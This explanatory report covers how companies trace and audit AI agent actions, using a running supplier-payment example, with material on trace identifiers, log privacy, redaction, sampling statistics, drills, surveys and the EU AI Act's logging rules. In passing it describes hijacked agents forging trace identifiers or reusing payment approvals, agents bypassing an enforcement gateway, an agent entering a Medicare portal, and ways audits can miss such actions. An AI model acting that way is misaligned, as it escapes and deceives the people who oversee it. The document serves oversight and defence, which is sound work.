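Alice's request passes through the assistant, the payment agent, the gateway, the payment service and a connection to the bank, and each may keep its own log. A trace identifier is a label that every service copies into its log and passes on with each call. Each service usually also records identifiers for its own step and the step that called it, so an investigator can rebuild the order of events even if the machines' clocks disagree.

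In this example, the payment service ignores the identifier:

```
log of            trace   step   called by   record
assistant 4       5b1e    a1     -           settle approved invoices
payment agent 17  5b1e    b7     a1          pay invoice 8841
gateway           5b1e    c3     b7          90417, allow
payment service   -       -      -           1,800 EUR to supplier-311
bank connection   9f02    d5     -           transfer of 1,800 EUR sent
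```

The bank connection received no identifier, so it created a new one, 9f02. A search for 5b1e ends at the gateway, and a search for 9f02 finds a transfer that nobody seems to have requested. If the payment service stored the decision record's number, the investigator can still connect the service's entry to the gateway's. Otherwise they have to match the entries by time, payee and amount, which fails if instances 17 and 18 each paid the same supplier 1,800 euros within a second or so.

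A gap like this can also make it impossible to tell whether an action broke a rule. In Zhao's constructed email case, the agent's log for one message contains no approval and no identifier linking it to other records, and the firm has lost the authorization server's log for that hour. The approval may have been in the lost log, or it may never have existed. Zhao recommends reporting the message as undecidable and the missing log as a separate fault, instead of treating the missing approval as a violation.

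The company can prevent most gaps by having each service reject requests without an identifier. If that would disrupt too much work, the gateway can add an identifier and record that it did so. Outside companies may not pass the identifier on, so the payment service should also store the bank's reference number for each transfer.

A hijacked agent could copy a trace identifier from another task. Putting the identifier in the signed delegation token, as Prasad and colleagues propose for their workflow identifier, makes this harder. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead store the hash of the requesting agent's log entry in the record of the delegated job, so any later change to the original request breaks the link.

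They also tested these links on a simulated incident. A keyword search for delegations found 13 events, only one of them relevant, while a search that followed the link found only that one. They chose the questions themselves and compared their system with plain text logs, so a good commercial search tool might narrow the difference. Neither kind of link helps with agents that break in from outside, because they have no reason to carry a genuine identifier. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face had to match their records through a storage account and a hostname.

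### Records of an agent are also records of its user

The records that allow Alice's company to trace a payment also show when she works, what she asks for and which documents she needs. If she also uses an assistant for private tasks, the records may include her medical appointments. Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over more human activities, information about agents may amount to information about their users. This information may be easier to collect than information about people acting for themselves, because a single company runs the agents and can see all their inputs and outputs. That company, or a government with power over it, could use the records for surveillance.

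One response is to collect less data. Chan and colleagues suggest matching the amount to the risk of the activity. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's written reasoning out of their records, partly for privacy and partly because model vendors may forbid storing it. Investigators then lose evidence about the agent's purpose, which was central to the dispute over the Hugging Face attack. Recording only risky actions also requires somebody to recognise the risk beforehand. When one of OpenAI's agents left a note in Artifactory in May 2026 asking for a missing file, the note would probably have seemed harmless.

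The other response is to restrict who can read the records. Chan and colleagues distinguish granularity, which is how much detail a reader gets, from quantity, which is how many records the reader can open.

| Limit | What the reader gets | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity: totals only | 412 payments in March, 3 refused | Every individual action |
| Granularity: names removed | Each payment, with a code in place of Alice's name | The person at the start of the delegation chain |
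| Granularity: names included | The full record | Nothing, but the reader can follow Alice's work |
| Quantity: approved searches | Records that match a search someone has approved | Patterns that nobody thought to search for |
| Quantity: specified records on request | Particular records, for a compelling reason | Time, and any record they don't already know to ask for |
| Quantity: all records | The whole log | Nothing, but the reader can watch everyone |

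Chan and colleagues recommend giving each reader the least access that serves a legitimate purpose. An investigator could start with records that have no names and ask a third party to approve disclosing a name when the evidence justifies it. Removing names gives limited protection, because colleagues may know that only Alice was settling invoices at 14:02. It can also hide problems that are visible only when one person's records are combined. Chan and colleagues note that the US regulator of commodity trading collects identifying information on large traders so that it can combine their activity across accounts and brokers. Similarly, someone who split a payment between two agents might escape notice if each agent's records used a different code for that person.

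Encryption can enforce some of these limits. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, derived from a key for the whole batch. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand gets three keys and can check the decrypted contents against the hashes in the log. The limit depends on the company's cooperation and the auditor's restraint, since a court could order the company to hand over the batch key and then read every event in the batch.

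Who holds the records also matters. Chan and colleagues suggest data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide how others may use the data. This would reduce the company's power over Alice, but an investigator would need the trust's consent, which could take days to get even if the incident lasts only hours. An auditor who holds only the outside anchor gains no such power over Alice, because a Merkle root reveals nothing useful about her work.

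### Deleting contents without breaking the chain

Deleting old records protects Alice, but removing an entry from a hash chain looks the same as tampering. Kodathala's solution is to keep the entries and delete only their encrypted contents:

1. The gateway stores messages, tool arguments and results in encrypted form. The entry's hash covers a hash of the contents and the decision, but not the encrypted data.
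2. When the retention period ends, a program clears the encrypted data and marks the entry as redacted.
3. The program adds a new entry to the chain recording the deletion.

The chain still verifies because every value that went into its hashes is still there. An investigator can prove that the gateway allowed a payment at 14:02, but can no longer read the payee or the amount from the log. If the bank has kept the payment details, the investigator may be able to hash the original request again and confirm that it matches.

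A snooper can use the same method to recover deleted details. Suppose someone knows everything about a deleted request except its amount, which was at most 2,000 euros. There are only 200,000 possible amounts in cents, and a computer can quickly hash them all to find the one that matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the contents before hashing them and later deleting both, but then the investigator can't confirm the bank's copy either.

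Destroying a key instead of the data works only if nobody can recover the key. In the system Bindschaedler and colleagues built, deleting the key for one event does not make the event unreadable while the batch key exists, because anyone with the batch key can derive the event's key again. The company has to destroy or replace the batch key, after re-encrypting any other events it wants to keep. It must also clear any backup copies. Whether this counts as erasure under European data protection law depends partly on whether the remaining information can still be linked to Alice.

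If records are deleted too early, an incident may never be discovered. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal on June 18, but the company began reviewing past runs only after the Hugging Face case in late July. If it had deleted the contents of its runs after 30 days, the evidence would have been gone before anyone looked for it. A thief inside a company could also try to have records deleted early. The entry recording the deletion would show when it happened, but the contents would still be lost. For that reason, nobody should be able to order the deletion of records about their own agents.

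## Testing whether the records answer the questions

A company can test its records before anything goes wrong by investigating an ordinary action as if it were an incident. Infosecurity Magazine suggests choosing one agent in production and one consequential action it took last week, then explaining that action using only existing records. The six questions about a single action work well for this.

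### The six-question audit

The audit takes four steps.

1. Someone who does not run the agents chooses the action from the records of the system it affected, such as the bank statement. Choosing from the agents' own records would leave out any action those records lack.
2. An investigator who had no part in the action answers the six questions from existing records alone. They may not ask Alice what she remembers, because in a real investigation she might have left the company or be a suspect.
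3. For each answer, the investigator notes which record it came from, who wrote that record, and any assumption they had to make.
4. They mark each answer as fixed beforehand, inferred or missing.

An answer is fixed beforehand if a record shows that a component outside the agent's control established it before the action ran. It is inferred if the investigator had to add an assumption. It is missing if there is no record, or if the records fit several answers equally well. Nobody can fix an outcome in advance, so for the third question the investigator marks what the agent requested and checks the outcome against the payment service's log.

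The table applies this to Alice's 1,800-euro payment. In the weak deployment, the company has the log line from the shared account, its policy archive, the account's current settings and Alice's chat with the assistant. In the strong one, it also has decision record 90417.

| Question | Weak deployment | Strong deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | Missing: six active agents fit the log line | Fixed: instance 17 proved that it held its own key |
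| For whom? | Inferred from the chat, assuming nobody else asked for this payment | Fixed: the signed chain starts with Alice |
| What did it do? | Inferred from the outcome, assuming the service paid what the agent requested | Fixed: the record has the payee and amount, and the service's log confirms them |
| Under which policy? | Inferred from the archive, assuming the payment service applied version 12 | Fixed: the record has the version and its hash |
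| With which effective permissions? | Inferred from today's settings, assuming nobody has changed them | Fixed: up to 2,000 euros, until 14:07 |
| For what purpose? | Inferred from the chat, assuming this payment belonged to Alice's task | Fixed for the stated task only |

The weak deployment has one missing answer and five inferred ones. If each inference independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

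A completed field doesn't always settle the question, because the agent may have filled it in. To check, the company can have two agent instances make the same request and compare the records. If the records differ only in fields the agents filled in, the records cannot prove which agent acted. The investigator should also rerun version 12 of the policy on the recorded facts to see whether it gives the recorded verdict.

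*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the share of relevant actions that appear in the records from the share of required fields that survive for each action. A company could have a record for 99% of its payments, but if none included the policy version, it could not check any payment against the policy in force. Zhao found a similar gap in the IETF WIMSE working group's draft on agent authentication, whose seven minimum audit fields include the action requested but not details such as the recipient. A company that logged only those fields could show that an agent created a payment, but not whom it paid.

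The investigator should also look for earlier attempts at the same action. In an example from Nian and colleagues, the records show that an agent queried customer data and then sent an email. They don't show that a policy check blocked the first version of the email or that a person approved the second. Without a record of those steps, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary email from an attempt to get around the policy.

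When the records can't answer a question, someone has to fix them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes an agent's developer responsible for building logs that capture tool calls, their parameters and outcomes, and rejected plans. The organisation that deploys the agent has to configure and protect those logs. When several agents work together, the paper makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping their records consistent. A company that buys its agents should therefore run the audit before signing the contract, while it can still ask the vendor for missing fields.

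### Stating a claim that records can settle

One good result doesn't show that the company handles its other payments equally well. For that, it needs to test a claim about all of them, and "our agents make only authorised payments" is too vague to test. Under Zhao's definition, an auditable claim specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Alice's company could write:

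```
policy     payments policy, version 12
actions    supplier payments by agents, 1-31 March
records    decision records, written by the enforcement point
           payment log, written by the payment service
rule       each payment matches one decision record with the
           verdict "allow", the same payee and the same amount,
           and version 12 allows it on the recorded facts
```

A single proven violation contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, the company has to show that its records cover every payment and that each payment complied. If the records neither contradict nor support the claim, it is undecidable and the auditor names the missing record. The company should write down the claim and these criteria before anyone opens the records, or it may be tempted to narrow the claim once it finds an awkward payment.

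### Counting from the payment service's side

Suppose the payment service received 10,000 calls from agents in March, and the company can match 9,940 of them to decision records. The other 60 (0.6%) either bypassed the enforcement point or lost their records afterwards.

An auditor who samples the decision records cannot find these 60 calls, because they have no records. Even if the auditor checks all 9,940 records and finds every one correct, the calls will not turn up. The auditor has to start from the payment service's list and look for a record matching each call.

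Each payment has to match exactly one record, with the same payee and amount. Without this check, a hijacked agent could reuse an approved payment's number for a second payment unnoticed. Comparing totals can miss unrecorded payments. If 60 payments have no record and 60 approved requests failed before they reached the service, both lists still contain 10,000 entries. Calls made just before midnight on the last day may appear in different months in the two lists, so the auditor should include a few minutes before and after the month.

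Sixty gaps in the numbering of the decision records would suggest that records were lost, while no gaps would suggest that the 60 calls bypassed the check. If the calls did bypass it and all came from one maintenance script, for example, the company would need to route that script through the enforcement point. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes links between decision records that also let an auditor see which ones are missing.

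The company can say that 60 payments, or 0.6% of the total, lack a decision record, and that it cannot determine whether they complied with the payments policy. Until it has an explanation, they are not proof that an agent broke the policy, because some may have been ordinary bills whose records were lost.

The payment service's list may be incomplete, so the company should also compare it with the bank's. If an agent pays with a stolen company card on an outside website, the payment may appear in neither the decision records nor the payment service's log.

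### How much a random sample proves

A computer can match all 10,000 calls quickly, so the auditor has no reason to sample them. A random sample of 300 calls from the payment service's list would have about a 16% chance of missing all 60 unmatched calls.

Sampling is useful for checks that need a person, such as whether a reviewer approved the right invoice. Suppose the true failure rate is p and an auditor checks n randomly chosen actions. The chance of finding no failures is:

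```
(1 - p)^n

with p = 1% and n = 300:   0.99^300 = 0.049
```

If at least 1% of actions failed, a sample of 300 would have less than a 5% chance of containing no failures. So if the auditor finds none, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For any large sample with no failures, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the sample size.

| Actions checked, none failed | Upper limit on the failure rate | Work at 10 minutes each |
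|---|---|---|
| 52 (one a week for a year) | About 6% | 9 hours |
| 300 | About 1% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 500 hours |

One failure in 300 raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%. If an action's records are missing, the auditor should not replace it with an easier one, because that would remove the failures the sample is meant to find.

Sampling also tends to miss rare events. If one of the 10,000 payments went to a thief, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. The company might therefore check every payment above a certain amount by hand and sample only the rest.

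### Live exercises

Last week's records may contain no revoked credentials and no attempts to exceed a limit. A company has to create these cases itself, preferably with a test supplier whose bank account it controls, so that a mistake costs nothing.

One test uses a request that must be denied, such as a payment of 3,500 euros requested by an agent with a limit of 2,000. The test passes if no money moves and the record contains the refusal and the rule behind it. The tester then sends the same request straight from the agent's machine to the payment service, to check that the agent cannot bypass the gateway. The test should also include a request that the policy allows, to catch a gateway that refuses everything.

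The tester revokes instance 17's credential at 10:00 and has the instance request a one-cent payment every ten seconds. The time of the last successful request shows how long revocation takes. If credentials last five minutes and there is no revocation list, requests could succeed until almost 10:05. The tester should also try using a copy of the credential, without its private key, from another machine, and that attempt should fail immediately.

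In one test, the assistant starts another payment agent halfway through a batch of invoices. The new agent should have its own identity, a chain of authority that leads back to Alice, and a limit no higher than the assistant's. The tester then revokes Alice's authority and checks whether the new agent stops too. A company can easily overlook sub-agents started mid-task if it tests only the agents it registered in advance.

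In a **timed attribution drill**, the organiser gives an investigator only what an outsider would know, such as "supplier-311 received 1,800 euros at 14:02", and starts a clock. The investigator has to identify the agent instance, the delegation chain and the policy version, then stop the agent and find out whom to notify. The organiser times each part separately. In the incidents of 2026, some teams identified the source within an hour, but affected organisations sometimes waited weeks to be notified.

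The drill should sometimes take place at night and use an action from several months ago. In some rounds, the organiser should choose a payment that a person made, so the right answer is that no agent was responsible. In others, the organiser should delete a necessary record from the investigator's copy of the logs, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A team that identifies an agent anyway might blame the wrong one in a real incident.

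Few organisations seem to run such tests. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down AI systems. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 58% said detecting and responding to agent incidents took five hours or longer.

Passing a few exercises is weak statistical evidence. If 20 forbidden requests all fail, the success rate for such requests could still be as high as 14%. A real attacker would also look for requests the tester didn't think of. The exercises are mainly useful for finding faults, because a single forbidden payment that succeeds proves that the check has a hole.

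### Stricter requirements for agents that move money

An agent that pays suppliers needs stronger records than one that summarises public documents. Infosecurity Magazine recommends stronger evidence for agents that move money, modify records, send messages outside the company or access production systems. Nian and colleagues leave each organisation to set its own thresholds. The values below are illustrative starting points, not taken from a standard.

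| Requirement | Summarises public documents | Edits internal records | Moves money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers fixed beforehand | Agent type and owner | Instance, chain, request, permissions and policy | All of these and the stated task |
| If the record cannot be saved | Continue and raise an alert | Stop edits | Stop payments |
| Matching against the resource's log | Monthly sample | Every edit, daily | Every payment, hourly |
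| Calls without a record | Up to 1% | Investigate every one | Investigate every one and pause the route it used |
| Longest time to revoke access | One day | Five minutes | Before the next payment |
| Longest time to attribute an action | Two working days | Four hours | One hour |

The company should choose the column based on what an agent can do rather than its intended purpose. For example, a document summariser that can also send email needs stricter controls than its description suggests. The company should reassess an agent before letting it use a new tool.

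In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, 53% of companies said they let agents act on their own for low-risk tasks but require human review for higher-risk actions. Companies need records just as much when a human reviews the action, because they have to show what the reviewer approved.

### How many organisations can trace their agents

Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that 28% of surveyed organisations could reliably trace agent actions to a human or system in all their environments, 46% in some and 9% in none, while 16% were unsure. Surapani and colleagues describe the 28% as able to find a human sponsor, but the published wording also counts tracing an action to a system, so the share that can always find a responsible person may be lower.

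The survey had 285 responses from IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. Strata, which sells identity software for agents, paid for it and helped write the questions, according to a press release from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026). With a random sample of this size, the 28% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, but the sample in an online survey like this is probably not random.

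*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a second survey, in which 69% of respondents agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to "the underlying context or initiator". Most of the apparent conflict with the first survey may come from the wording. Only 25% strongly agreed and 44% somewhat agreed, which is close to the first survey's 28% who could trace actions everywhere and 46% who could do so in some places. The Cloud Security Alliance ran this survey too, in January 2026, with 228 responses and sponsorship from another identity vendor, Aembit.

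*Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026), by the vendor Gravitee, reports that only one in eight organisations could fully reconstruct what an agent had done 30 days earlier, based on an October 2026 survey of 900 senior technology leaders in the United States and Britain. In a February survey of 300 enterprise leaders by Arkose Labs, another vendor, 26% were very confident they could prove that an agent had caused an incident (Stojan, *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, 2026).

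All four sponsors sell products that a worried reader might buy. ISACA has a less direct interest, although it sells training and qualifications in AI auditing. Its poll had more than 3,400 respondents but asked about AI systems in general. ISACA (2026) found that 43% were highly confident their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators.

Survey answers about stopping an AI system can depend heavily on the wording and the respondents. In the same poll, 32% believed they could halt an AI system within an hour, and ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 56% did not know how long it would take. In the Gravitee survey, only 6% could revoke an agent's access within an hour. The gap between 32% and 6% is too large for chance to explain, but the two surveys asked different people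 about different things.

The surveys suggest that between an eighth and just over a quarter of organisations believe they can fully trace their agents' actions. None of the surveys required respondents to produce the records for an actual action. The share that can do so may be lower, because people who have never tried to answer the six questions may not know what their records are missing.

### What the EU AI Act requires

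The European Union's AI Act sets rules on logs only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for uses listed in its Annex III, such as recruitment, and systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, while one that pays supplier invoices probably would not.

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, support monitoring after its sale, and let the organisation that uses it monitor its operation. The level of traceability must suit the system's intended purpose.

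The article does not expressly require an agent instance identifier, a delegation chain, effective permissions or a policy version. It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list does not include who authorised the search.

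| Question | What Article 12 expressly requires |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | Nothing about an agent or instance |
| For whom? | Nothing about a delegation chain |
| What did it do? | Events relevant to risk and monitoring |
| Under which policy? | Nothing |
| With which effective permissions? | Nothing |
| For what purpose? | No record of the task, though the system's intended purpose determines how much traceability it needs |

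A log could therefore meet the express wording of Article 12 and still fail the six-question audit. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a stricter reading, under which logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI systems share, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody carried out. The argument is reasonable given Article 12's aim of traceability, but regulators or courts may not accept it.

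The Act as adopted in 2024 sets retention rules in Article 19 for providers, which develop the systems or have them developed, and in Article 26 for deployers, which use them. Both must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Neither article requires the logs to record identity, permissions or policy version. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes made by the 2026 amendment, and a company should check the current wording before it sets a deletion date.

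The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It gives companies more time to comply with the rules for high-risk systems. The logging duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from August 2, 2028 to the products in Annex I.

Six months may be too short for an investigation such as OpenAI's, which in October 2026 went back to runs from November 2025.
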